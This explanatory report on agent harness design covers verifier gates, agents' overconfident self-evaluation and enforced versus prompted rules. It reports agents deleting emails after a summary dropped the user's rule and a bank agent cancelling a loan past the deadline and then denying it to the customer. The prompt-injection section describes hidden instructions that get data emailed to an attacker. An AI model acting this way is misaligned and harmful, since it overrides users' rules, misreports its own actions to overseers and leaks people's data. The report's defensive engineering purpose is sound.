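With one retry, the realistic gate in the last row is far worse than no gate, because in almost every run it rejects both attempts at some step and the run stops. With unlimited retries, it triples the success rate and uses about 1.2 attempts per step. These figures are only an illustration, because the verifier judged whole tasks and might do better or worse on single steps.

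In the experiment, a rejection didn't lead to a retry, so the verifier reduced the number of wrong results accepted but couldn't produce more correct ones. A rejection also came too late to reverse a refund the agent had already paid. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the value of such a check depends on how much damage a wrongly accepted result would do.

A gate can also pass uncertain decisions to a larger model, as in the cost-saving system described in *Thinking Fast, Anywhere* (2026), where a small model makes most decisions. Without the gate, short workflows that mainly sorted requests still worked, but success on ALFWorld's household tasks fell from 96.3% to 40.3%. This fits the idea that gates matter more in long chains, but exploring a house is also a different kind of task from sorting requests, so length may not be the only reason.

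### Models as judges of their own work

Current models still rate their own work too highly. In *AgentTime* (2026), agents wrote programs and estimated how well these would score on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 percentage points on average, and their estimates were only weakly related to their actual scores. GPT-5.6 Sol estimated scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%. In one case, two models recognised that the work had gone badly but still estimated around 70%, and they scored 7% and 14.5%.

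*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that overconfidence fell steadily across the Claude models it tested, although no model was completely free of it.

An obvious remedy is to have a separate reviewer with a fresh context check the work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) tested this on 100 difficult software repairs. The reviewer ran on the same model as the agent that wrote the repair. It could read the project but not the test results, and it estimated the chance that the repair was correct.

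| Model | Repairs that worked | Reviewer's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

A developer could correct for overconfidence by raising the passing score, but no passing score would make these estimates a good gate, because they don't reliably separate repairs that worked from repairs that failed. When we compare the estimates for one working repair and one failed repair, the GPT reviewer's estimate is higher for the working repair about 58% of the time, the Claude reviewer's 55% and the Gemini reviewer's 51%. Guessing would give 50%.

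Kaddour and colleagues then told the reviewers to look for bugs instead of asking them whether the repair was correct. The share of failed repairs that received an estimate of at least 70% dropped from 72% to 45%. In one case, the standard reviewer gave a plausible one-line change an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would drop the new field from the output, and gave it 25%. The rate of ranking a working repair above a failed one didn't improve for GPT. For Claude it rose from 55% to 64%, though with 100 tasks this could be chance.

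All the reviewers rated code too highly, whichever model had written it, so favouritism towards their own model doesn't explain these results. GPT rated its own repairs 23 points higher than those of other models, but Gemini rated GPT's repairs higher than its own. Using a different company's model as the reviewer would therefore not reliably fix the problem.

The shop verifier did much better than these reviewers, even though it also ran on the same model as the agent. Perhaps a customer service mistake is often visible in the conversation, while a broken repair can look reasonable until somebody runs it. Models seem to be poor judges of their own work in general, but how poor depends heavily on the evidence they can see.

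### One agent against three

A well-known example of separate checking is a comparison that Anthropic published on 24 March 2026. Rajasekaran asked Claude Opus 4.5, in one sentence, for a program for making retro video games, with a level editor, an image editor and a mode for playing the result. He gave the request to a single agent, then to his harness, which has a planner, a generator that writes the code, and an evaluator.

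Understanding Data's *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design* reports that the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200, about 22 times as much.

The single agent's program looked about right at first, but the game didn't work. Characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to input, because the code that defined them had no working connection to the code that ran the game. Nothing on the screen indicated this. The harness produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, although his character overlapped with a platform after a jump and then got stuck at a wall that was too high.

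The evaluator's reports were specific enough to act on. According to a summary of the Anthropic post, one described a rectangle-fill tool that placed tiles only at the start and end of a mouse drag. Before tuning, the evaluator had dismissed real problems and tested superficially, without trying unusual cases. Even the tuned version missed bugs in features buried deep in the program.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the evaluator. The planner had turned the one-sentence request into a specification with 16 features and used a design guide to plan the program's appearance. The harness also had far more time and money. Rajasekaran doesn't report what a single agent would do with the same specification, or with $200. He tuned the evaluator to match his own judgement and then judged the two programs himself, knowing which was which.

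The comparison includes only one run of each system, so it can't give a success rate and provides little evidence about reliability. It does show that a single agent can deliver a program whose main function is broken. Anthropic is open about the evaluator's weaknesses.

### ZTE's Co-Sight study

A much larger comparison comes from the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE. *Co-Sight Harness* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow that turns customer requirements into technical designs in more than 200 steps. Originally, a single agent with a long prompt did all the work, and it completed only 50% of 120 cases without human help.

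The new system divides the work among 11 subagents and keeps the plan and the state of the task outside the conversation. Code permits only certain transitions between stages and prevents the agents from editing the files that control the process. At each gate, code checks whether the required files exist and are long enough, and review rules cover format and business content. If a stage fails, an agent can redo it up to three times. With the same model, the rate of unattended completion rose from 50% to 100%, and the average time per case fell from 440 minutes to 159.

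However, ZTE improved its search for background documents at the same time. Customers describe what they want in business language, while the company's knowledge base uses developers' terms, so the old search often missed relevant material. The new search raised the share of relevant documents found from 56% to 91.67%. The before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of better search from that of the gates.

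Completion is also a limited measure of quality. The finished requirements analyses contained 78% of the expected content, just short of the company's 80% target, and the component designs contained 59%. In the analysis of usage scenarios, more than half of what the system wrote did not match anything in the reference answer.

The researchers therefore added the parts one at a time in a separate experiment. They used 120 cases and ran each version 13 times. They measured quality with F1, which combines the share of the expected content that the output includes with the share of the output that belongs there. A perfect score is 1.

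| Version | Unattended completion | Quality (F1) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent with a long prompt | 50% | 0.27 | 440 minutes |
| With gates, stored state and fixed transitions | 75% | 0.33 | 250 minutes |
| With better retrieval | 60% | 0.52 | 400 minutes |
| With both | 90% | 0.57 | 170 minutes |
| Longer prompt and more retries, with as much computing as both | 60% | 0.34 | 415 minutes |

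The gates and stored state improved completion more, while retrieval improved quality more. The last row is a control that Anthropic's comparison lacks. Using the same amount of computing for a longer prompt and more retries raised completion by only 10 points, so extra computing alone doesn't explain the gain.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues removed parts from the full system, which completed 88.3% of cases. Completion fell to 65.8% without the gates and the chance to redo a failed stage, and to 70.8% without stored state. When the same agent produced and evaluated the work, completion fell only to 84.2%, a difference that may well be chance, and quality scores rose slightly. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to inflated self-grading, which is odd because they also say a separate evaluation system produced those scores. On this evidence, having gates mattered more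 than having a separate agent do the evaluation.

These numbers call for caution, partly because the study comes from the company that built the system. The single agent also completed exactly 50% of cases in exactly 440 minutes in the original comparison and in both experiments. The paper describes the experiments as independent and using different cases, but doesn't explain the match. The software that ZTE released doesn't enforce the limit on repeated attempts, so outsiders can't check the results simply by running it.

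### Gates that let everything through

In the 30 days before it introduced the new system, ZTE found that 7 of its 12 review rule files were empty. The software treated an empty file as if all its rules had passed, so it approved anything that relied on those files. The records did not distinguish these approvals from real ones, so the reviews looked complete.

In the 200-step example, suppose 12 rule files each cover an equal share of the steps, but 7 are empty. If the gates using the other 5 catch 90% of errors and allow one retry, the chance of success is about 28%, not 80%. Someone who sees an approval at every step would have no reason to suspect that the chance is lower.

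Testing each gate on work with a known fault would immediately reveal an empty rule file. In the migration, the company could put a call to the old library back into a finished module and check whether the tests fail.

### Where a check gets its evidence

Adding another reviewer at the end can make results worse. *Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads records of failed runs and proposes changes to an existing harness. Some of the proposals added auditors that re-examined every finished answer. On a benchmark of long agent records, the auditors corrected 5 wrong answers and spoiled 9 correct ones. On another, about long conversations, they corrected 2 and spoiled 6. These numbers are small, but the auditors spoiled more answers than they corrected on both benchmarks.

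Parashar and colleagues kept only checks that ran earlier in the process. One compared each new memory entry with its source text before the system saved it. Another required a coding agent to list what its change must not break and write a small test script before it edited any existing file. On eight difficult command-line tasks, a harness with this rule and three other changes raised the share of hidden tests passed from 63.7% to 70.3%, at nearly the same cost. No run passed all the tests for any task, so this is evidence only of better partial work.

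Without external structure, agents tend to check their work late. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) found that single agents on long tasks spent at most 14% of their output on verification, most of it just before they stopped. Every successful run included some verification, but that doesn't prove that checking caused the success, because an agent whose program never runs has little to verify.

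What the check can observe also matters. *StructAgent* (2026) describes an agent that operates ordinary computer programs, with a verifier that must confirm each piece of progress before the system records it. The verifier helped most when it could inspect files, command output or web addresses. It was weaker in spreadsheets and presentations, where it often had to judge success from how the screen looked.

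A reviewer with good evidence can still weigh it badly. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a model judging whether an agent had moved 21 files correctly received a false message that an expert had found the run unsuccessful. The model confirmed that all 21 files had moved, then called one requirement debatable and failed the run with a score of 45%. A confident claim of success from the writing agent might sway a judge in the other direction, so keeping such claims out of the judge's context seems sensible.

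Separate contexts can also help when checking draft answers. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a system that compares several drafts. One model run investigates the claims the drafts disagree on, and another challenges the claims they agree on, since all the drafts may share a mistake. Putting both investigations into one context was cheaper but lowered the score on all five benchmarks.

These results support external checks based on evidence the writing model can't produce just by claiming success, such as a test run or a list of opened files. They give much less support to the idea that a second model is automatically a better judge than the first.

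### Whether the order of steps matters

Comparisons of complete harnesses suggest that the software around the model can make a large difference. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) cites a test of one model in eight harnesses, in which success on the same 25 tasks ranged from 68% to 88%. The best and worst of the eight differed by five tasks, so much of the gap could be chance. *A²E* (2026) compared nine harnesses on GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar success rates on search tasks but considerable variation on simulated customer service. Harnesses differ in their prompts, tools and much else, so we can't tell from either comparison whether fixing the order of steps in code makes an agent more reliable.

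Zhang and colleagues came closer in a separate experiment with the simulated shop. Some agents received a plan that a person or program had prepared for that task. Others received the same number of words from the shop's policies in shuffled order, to control for the effect of extra text. The plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points (90% interval 1.15 to 13.36), mostly on the more complex tasks. But the agents could depart from the plan, so the experiment measured the value of good advice rather than of enforced steps.

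In the study by Fan and colleagues, plans mainly helped weaker models succeed and stronger ones save money, but those plans came from the models themselves. Meyerson and colleagues let code control every step of their million-move puzzle, but they already knew the right procedure. Co-Sight combined fixed transitions with gates and stored state, and the researchers never tested it with only the transitions removed.

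The company therefore has a good reason to run the migration's tests itself, if the tests detect the old library. It needs a separate reason to fix the order of the modules, because a strict order can also block a repair, as it did with modules 73 and 110.

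## Whether rules should be enforced or only requested

A gate that misses one error in ten can still make the migration far more reliable, because an engineer can repair the few faulty modules that get through. But if the agent can also reach the company's live customer database, deleting that database even once is unacceptable, and a high average success rate is weak evidence that the agent never will.

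### 99.9% compliance over 10,000 actions

Suppose an agent follows a rule in its prompt 99.9% of the time. Over 10,000 actions where it could break the rule, it will do so ten times on average. If the violations are independent, the chance that it never breaks the rule is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

It is also hard to show by testing that an agent follows rules reliably enough. After n tests without a violation, the true violation rate could still be about 3/n, because an agent with that rate passes all n tests about 5% of the time.

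| Compliance per action | Expected violations in 10,000 actions | Chance of none | Clean tests needed to support this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | practically 0 | 300 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.005% | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 37% | 30,000 |
| 99.9999% | 0.01 | 99% | 3 million |

The tests would also have to resemble real use, including attempts to trick the agent. Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* describes a test of an early refund agent at Salesforce. An engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email", and the agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared the refund. In the later design, the refund step becomes available only after a verification function returns success, whatever the customer writes. The function can have bugs, but a developer can test it directly, and a fix applies to every later case.

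*From Prompts to Contracts* (Ahn and Kim, 2026) compares requested and enforced rules using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. The agent writes briefings on Korean companies and must not recommend buying or selling shares or reveal internal identifiers. With the rules only in the prompt, it broke none of them in 90 ordinary runs but broke a rule in all 30 runs designed to provoke a violation. When code checked each answer and replaced any that failed with one assembled by a fixed program, no violations reached the reader. The 30 runs came from only ten scenarios, so they don't give a general failure rate, but they show that an agent with no violations on ordinary requests can still break its rules when provoked.

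### Instructions in long sessions

An agent that works for days may also lose an instruction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, with the rule "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction at 100,000 tokens, a message told it to continue but did not approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the rule. When the message repeated the rule, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

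In broader tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such rules on average. Wang and colleagues then had a small model read the user's messages and copy every rule into a separate list, which the software attached to the summary. The list kept over 90% of the rules. On questions with one permitted and one forbidden option, models with the list chose the permitted one 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% for models with the summary alone. The list adds little overhead, but the model still decides whether to follow the rules. If the harness had withheld the delete tool until the user approved, the emails would have been safe whatever the summary contained.

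It is less clear how often lost rules cause violations in practice. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in coding sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 rules (29%) that the summary had dropped and that became relevant again, compared with 26 of the 137 (19%) that it had kept. The difference could be due to chance.

Compliance can also decline without compaction. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, accuracy in following a single constraint fell by 26% between the first turn and the last, and by 63% when new constraints were added throughout the conversation. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% for each additional function an agent wrote, although the decline was uneven and the study was not designed to measure it.

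Agents may stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on a debugging task with three things they had to write and five they had to avoid. Models kept adding a required status line nearly every time, but most increasingly broke the prohibitions as the context grew, though one model, Gemma 4 31B, hardly broke any. Monitoring only the status line would not have revealed these violations. The rules concerned formatting, so the result may not apply to a ban on deleting data.

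### The same model in five harnesses

The most direct evidence on how much a harness changes compliance comes from *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026), which tested four mid-sized open models in five harnesses at a simulated bank, with 156 cases for each combination. The bank had a 1,746-word manual, based mostly on EU law, that covered matters such as refunds, identity checks and suspicious transfers. The simulated tools carried out every request, even forbidden ones. A case counted as correct if the agent did everything the manual required and nothing it forbade.

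| Harness | Correct cases, all models | Qwen3.8-flash-next |
|---|---|---|
| Code looks up the facts, and the model makes one decision | 90.5% | 91.7% |
| Tool loop with the full manual | 88.8% | 89.7% |
| Tool loop, manual available only by search | 87.3% | 82.1% |
| Tool loop with a long customer history | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Tool loop with a reviewer | 92.1% | 93.6% |

The Qwen model ranked first of the four with the reviewer and last when it had to search for the rules. The harness made no detectable difference for deepseek-v4.1-flash. The difference in the effect between models fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Huyut also cites two studies with smaller effects. Gringras found that the harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in measured safety, and the coding benchmark SABER found nearly identical rates of harmful violations under three frameworks. Although its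 harness may not matter much, a company can't rely on a compliance score measured in a different one.

The reviewer was the same model in a separate call, and it could block an action or message before it took effect. It reduced the share of cases with violations from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the agent refuse more legitimate requests. It didn't help with the rule that customers may cancel a loan only within 14 days of signing. The agents often miscounted the days, and the reviewer probably did too, but ordinary code can do that calculation reliably.

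Code may be less necessary for enforcing rules about the order of steps, such as checking a customer's identity before disclosing account details. The tool loop with the full manual never broke such a rule in 144 relevant cases, though by the 3/n rule this is compatible with a violation rate as high as about 2%. All four models ran with reasoning switched off, so stronger models might also count the days correctly.

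### How software enforces a rule

To enforce a rule, the software treats the model's tool request as a proposal. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness built on this separation, in which the host program decides whether a proposed action may run. They don't claim that it guarantees safety. For the migration, the checks might look like this:

```
for each tool request:
    tool not on this agent's list       -> refuse
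    write outside the current module    -> refuse
    request exceeds a coded limit       -> refuse and give the reason
    irreversible effect                 -> ask a person
    a check crashes                     -> refuse
    otherwise                           -> run the tool and log it
```

The first way to enforce a rule is to withhold the tools an agent would need to break it. An agent that only reviews code, for example, gets tools for reading files and none for writing them. Developers can also withhold a tool until certain conditions are met. In the state machine behind Salesforce's Agentforce product, a bank transfer tool stays off the model's list until code has checked the accounts, the amount and the limit. Salesforce warns developers never to let the model set the variable that makes the tool available.

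Withholding a delete tool achieves little if the agent also has a command line, because it can delete files there. The restriction therefore has to apply to the whole environment. The operating system should deny the agent's account permission to write anywhere except the current module's folder, and the database should give it a read-only login. Forbidding writes by default also protects folders that nobody thought about.

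The third line covers rules that depend on the content of a request. The simulated bank limited a private customer's fee refunds to €50 per conversation. Code that enforces this limit has to add up all the refunds in the conversation, because two €30 refunds would each pass if checked separately.

Before an irreversible action, the harness pauses and shows a person the exact request. The person's approval should apply only to that request, so that an agent with permission to delete a test table can't use that permission to delete the customer table.

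None of these checks helps if the agent's own code can find a password and contact the database directly. The harness should therefore keep passwords and access tokens outside the sandbox, which is easier when the harness and sandbox are separate, as in Anthropic's hosted service. The agent sends its request to a small program outside the sandbox, which checks the request, adds the token to it and forwards it. The program then returns the result to the agent without revealing the token.

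### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

An attacker may be able to misuse an agent's legitimate permission to send email. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or a database entry. The model receives this text in the same context as the user's request and may follow the hidden instructions.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, limits the effect of untrusted text on an agent by fixing the possible sequences of actions in advance. Willison describes it as an improved version of his own "dual LLM" pattern. One model writes a program from the user's request, without access to what the tools return. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

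Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, use the example of a user who wants a summary of all job applicants sent to Julie on Slack. For a single agent, the program could be:

```
applicants = query_database("all job applicants")
summary    = reading_model("Summarise this", applicants)
send_slack("Julie", summary)
```

Suppose a database entry contains an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. In an ordinary agent loop, the model reads the instruction and may request the email tool. In CaMeL, only the second model reads it, and the program has no line that sends an email.

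The attacker can still make the second model write a false summary. Untrusted text could also supply the recipient's address if the program takes it from a document. CaMeL therefore tracks where each value came from and can check it against a policy before every tool call. For example, a policy can ban sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

The protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the applicant task among three agents, each with its own CaMeL. The coordinating agent pasted the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's and wrote a program that also emailed the attacker. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately.

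They then tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each, without any policies on data. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the fix. Most of the gain came from older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and never on GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5 might do worse against attackers who adapt to it.

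On a separate benchmark without attacks, using CaMeL on each agent lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The fix lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the agent learned from a tool result that it needed another step that its program didn't contain.

Open-ended work makes this problem worse, since the program has to allow for everything the agent might find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, a standard prompt injection benchmark. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed 2.8 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task.

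Attacks can also fail because the agent does almost nothing. According to *CapLite* (2026), no attack succeeded against CaMeL running on the small model Granite-4.2-8B, but it completed fewer than 10% of its tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked every attack with its policy checks on, but completed far fewer tasks than with them off. Some attacks succeeded with the checks off. In one case, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The agent wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, so the fixed plan no longer restricted anything.

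CaMeL therefore suits short tasks with known steps and untrusted input, such as processing invoices that arrive by email. It doesn't suit the whole migration, because nobody can plan the edits in advance. The company could still protect the riskiest part by having a subagent without write access read the web pages about the new library. Code should then accept only specific items from the subagent, such as a function name and a version number, because a free-text summary could carry an attacker's instructions to the main agent.

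### Audit and repeatability

Businesses sometimes have to show that they followed a procedure, even if the result was correct. Salesforce makes this argument for its own product, Agentforce, so it has an interest in the conclusion, and it gives no measurements. An agent that chooses its own steps may handle two identical loan applications differently, and Salesforce says "the agent decided" isn't a defensible answer in a compliance review. In Agentforce, developers write the fixed steps as code and use the model where a step requires judgement or conversation. For example, code checks every transfer against the limit, and if the amount is too high, the model explains why to the customer.

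The argument combines the need for a complete record with the need for a repeatable process. A log of every tool call gives an auditor a complete record of what happened to a particular loan, even when the agent acts freely. Fixed steps become important when the auditor asks whether every applicant went through the same checks, or when an engineer has to reproduce a fault. Even with fixed steps, only the parts in code repeat exactly.

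Fixed steps can also be skipped. According to Salesforce's documentation, Agentforce skips the checks scheduled to run after the model's turn when a developer has marked an action's output for direct display to the user and the model decides to show it. Salesforce recommends moving essential checks to the start of the next stage.

The record must contain the agent's actions because its messages can misreport them. In Huyut's bank, 26% of the cases with a violation included a message denying the action the agent had taken. Typically, the agent cancelled a loan after the 14-day limit and then told the customer that it couldn't. Anyone reviewing only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. The customer's scripted second message assumed that the agent had refused, which may have encouraged these denials, so the exact share is uncertain.

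### Limits of enforcement

Code can enforce only rules that somebody can specify precisely. It can block a refund above €50, but it can't reliably check whether an agent is treating a customer fairly. Many vague rules have a precise part that code can enforce. Mui suggests asking how much room for interpretation each step can tolerate. An identity check can tolerate none, while the model can word a friendly request for an order number itself. Thoughtworks advises teams to turn a written instruction into an automatic check if agents keep ignoring it. Where code can't check a rule, a reviewing model can help, as in the bank example, but it only makes compliance more likely.

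A precise rule may also fail to serve its purpose. In Salesforce's transfer example, when a customer exceeds the limit, the agent offers to split the amount into several transfers. If the limit is meant to cap losses from fraud, the customer can still lose the full amount even though the software enforces the limit perfectly.

An agent can do harm without breaking any rule. In an example from Thoughtworks, an agent renames a data field in a billing service. It has permission to edit that service, and all of the service's tests pass, but two other services use the old name and stop working. Narrow permissions limit how far such damage can spread. Preventing it requires checking the effects of a change, such as by running the tests of every service that uses the field. Fixed plans have similar gaps, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output among the threats that CaMeL doesn't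 fully address.

Strict rules also block legitimate work. In a third version of their experiment, Ahn and Kim replaced the built-in check with a separate filter that could only pass, edit or refuse an answer. It let no violations through, but it refused 4 of the 90 ordinary requests and 28 of the 30 provoked ones, so only 88 of 120 runs produced an answer. The built-in check was just as strict and still answered all 120, because it could fall back on a safe answer. This suggests that how much legitimate work is lost depends largely on what happens after a refusal. In the migration, an agent that can't write to module 110 should be able to request access and give the reason, instead of using up its attempts on module 73.

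Human approval fails in a different way, when people stop reading the requests. Thoughtworks warns of this fatigue and recommends asking only about decisions that are irreversible or affect many systems, but it gives no data on how quickly attention fades. The problem is plausible from the workload alone, since approving 10,000 actions at ten seconds each would take almost 28 hours. If only one action in a hundred needs approval, the total falls to 17 minutes, and the reviewer has more time for each. It also helps if the request states the consequence, such as "delete 4,200 customer records", instead of the name of a script. An approval given without reading the request looks the same in the log as a careful one, much like the approvals from ZTE's empty rule files.

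## Whether structure stays useful as models improve

In his post on the three-agent harness, Rajasekaran of Anthropic writes that every component of a harness is based on an assumption about what the model can't do on its own. That assumption may be wrong from the start, or it may stop being true when a better model comes out. The component then adds time and expense without improving the result, and it may hinder the model.

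In the migration, the script hands out one module at a time on the assumption that an agent would lose track of 200 modules. If a later model can keep track of them, the script mainly stops the agent from editing modules 73 and 110 together.

*The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses*, by Zunic, takes the objection further than most. Zunic co-founded Browser Use, which makes software for agents that operate a web browser. The first version of the software had thousands of lines of code for finding and clicking on page elements. He now sees all such code as a constraint that the model has to work around. He would instead give the model an instruction file and a few Python helpers, and let it write whatever is missing. He does accept some limits, since his company earlier advised starting with the largest possible range of actions and then restricting it.

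### What the bitter lesson implies

Zunic's title refers to *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019) looks back on 70 years of research and concludes that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In chess, many researchers tried to program human understanding of the game, but the system that defeated Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton describes a similar pattern in Go, about 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. Each time, the built-in knowledge helped at first, then stopped helping and even held back progress.

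A script for migrating a module might tell the model to find the uses of the old library, rewrite them and then correct the errors. Those steps contain human knowledge about how to do the task. If Sutton's pattern holds for harnesses, the script will help a weak model but eventually limit a strong one.

The essay doesn't imply that developers should remove such scripts today. Sutton says built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and a company that wants to finish its migration this month has to use the models available now. He also doesn't say how to predict when a particular piece of knowledge will stop helping.

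Not all the software around a model contains knowledge of this kind. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation, and he wants researchers to build in methods that can discover solutions. A loop that runs the tests and tries again after a failure is a simple form of search. MAKER's voting also uses extra computation to improve accuracy, although the prompt contained a human strategy for the puzzle.

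Finally, Sutton writes about how systems become capable. A bank's €50 limit on refunds is a rule about what the bank allows, so a better way of processing refunds wouldn't make it obsolete.

*Harness as a Language* (2026) reports that once the agent loop gave the model enough freedom, prompting alone could produce memory and self-improvement, which usually require special harnesses. It suggests training models in a minimal loop so that they learn to construct workflows and tools themselves, which means agents would still use structure written by the model.

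### Anthropic's removal experiments

Anthropic has tested some of its assumptions by removing parts of its harnesses. It had added context resets because of Claude Sonnet 4.5's context anxiety, but described them as "dead weight" with Opus 4.5.

Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the harness that had built the game maker. His first version cut it back radically, but he couldn't match the earlier results or tell which of the missing parts had mattered. After that, he removed one component at a time. Opus 4.6 came out during this work, and Anthropic described it as better at planning, sustaining long tasks and finding its own mistakes, all of which the harness was meant to support.

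The old harness divided the work into sprints, each covering one feature and ending with an evaluation. With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed the sprints, and the model worked coherently for over two hours.

He kept the planner because, without it, the generator began building immediately and produced a program with fewer features. He also kept the evaluator but moved it to the end of the build. With Opus 4.5, the evaluator had found significant faults throughout the build. Opus 4.6 could do many of the same tasks reliably by itself, and for those the evaluator was a waste of money. It still helped with the parts at the edge of the model's ability.

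An evaluator can lose its value as models improve. Suppose, using invented figures for the migration, that it costs $2 per module and catches 90% of faults, and that each uncaught fault costs the company $100. If the model gets 10% of modules wrong, the evaluator prevents an average of $9 of damage per module. If a new model gets only 1% wrong, the evaluator prevents 90 cents of damage, which is less than its price. The break-even error rate is about 2.2%. But if each uncaught fault costs $10,000, the evaluator is worth its price until the error rate falls below one in 4,500 modules. A better model can therefore make a check unnecessary for cheap mistakes long before it does so for expensive ones.

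Removing one part at a time can also mislead, because parts affect each other. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports tests of two small models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. For the larger one, a stored ledger alone gave no measurable improvement over the bare model, but the ledger together with a file of lessons did. Someone who tested only the ledger would have discarded it. When two checks catch the same faults, removing either one changes nothing, so an engineer who concludes that both are useless and removes them will let the faults through.

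In the same tests, removing stored information or tools caused the largest losses for both models. The results offer little support for the idea that weak models mainly need stricter control. Removing the 9-billion-parameter model's exit gate, mid-run check or hard blocks made no measurable difference to its score. The exit gate did help the smaller model, which delivered a result on 88% of held-out tasks with it and 73% without it.

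### A music program for $124

Rajasekaran tried the simplified harness on a one-sentence request for a browser-based music production program. The run took about four hours and cost $124. The planner again turned the request into a full specification, and the build took most of the time.

The evaluator's first report praised the design but found that several central features appeared on screen but weren't fully usable. Users couldn't move clips along the timeline, the instruments had no control panels and the effects had no visual editors. After the generator worked on these, the second report listed further gaps. The recording button switched on and off but didn't record from the microphone, users couldn't split clips or resize them by dragging, and the effects had number sliders instead of the expected graphs.

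The finished program had a working arrangement view, mixer and playback controls. Rajasekaran made a short piece of music just by instructing its built-in agent, though he calls the program far from professional. The evaluator was of limited use for judging the music because Claude can't hear.

The recording button, like the game characters that didn't respond to input, was visible but didn't work, so Opus 4.6 still needed somebody or something to test its work. The run is weaker evidence about the sprints, because Rajasekaran removed them and moved the evaluator to the end at about the same time, and he doesn't report running the same request with the old harness. The run's lower cost doesn't settle the question either, because the game maker was a different program. Anthropic has also released several stronger models since, so the limit of what the model can do has probably moved again.

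### One long session against elaborate harnesses

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), by researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, reports a more rigorous test using tasks from MLE-bench, a collection of past machine learning competitions. An agent received the data and one graphics processor, and had up to 24 hours to train models and submit predictions. The researchers could then compare its score with those of the human competitors.

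One study started with a model that could only write code in a chat, and added parts of typical harnesses step by step. By far the largest gain came from letting the model read files and run code itself. The study then compared four ways of choosing which earlier solution the agent should build on, such as always taking the best one or starting afresh each time. None was significantly better than the others.

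They then let a single session run for the whole 24 hours, with no outside program choosing what to try next. This agent, called Malena, won medals in a larger share of the competitions than the versions with a prescribed search, by 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points. On a smaller set of tasks, the medal rate fell from 55.7% to 33.3% when three agents ran in parallel and could message each other.

Malena also outperformed four published harnesses when run with GLM 5.2, winning a medal in 62.5% of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the next best. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, the harness MLEvolve, which organises attempts in a search tree, had a higher average than Malena, although the difference could be due to chance. Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesise that companies now train their strongest models inside agent loops, and that this training replaces what harnesses used to supply.

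The researchers built Malena themselves, which might have given it an advantage, but they also fixed bugs in the competing harnesses and tried other settings for some. The tasks suit an agent that chooses its own steps, because it can measure its progress on part of the data at any time. The agents in ZTE's Co-Sight study had no such way to score a technical design, which may be why gates helped there.

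Even this minimal harness imposed some structure. Its code prompted the model to continue if it stopped before the time was up, allowed only certain commands, and stopped programs that were about to use up the computer's memory. An optional tool showed the model how much time was left. Removing this tool together with the tools for background jobs lowered the medal rate from 59.4% to 50.6%, while removing only the job tools didn't lower it.

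The single session also used many tokens because it sent its growing history with every call. Model use cost about $12 per run, compared with $2 for a harness that started fresh sessions, though renting the graphics processor for a day cost at least $24. In another test, the researchers made Malena compact its context whenever the context reached 64,000 tokens. Malena then won medals in 50% of runs instead of 57.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

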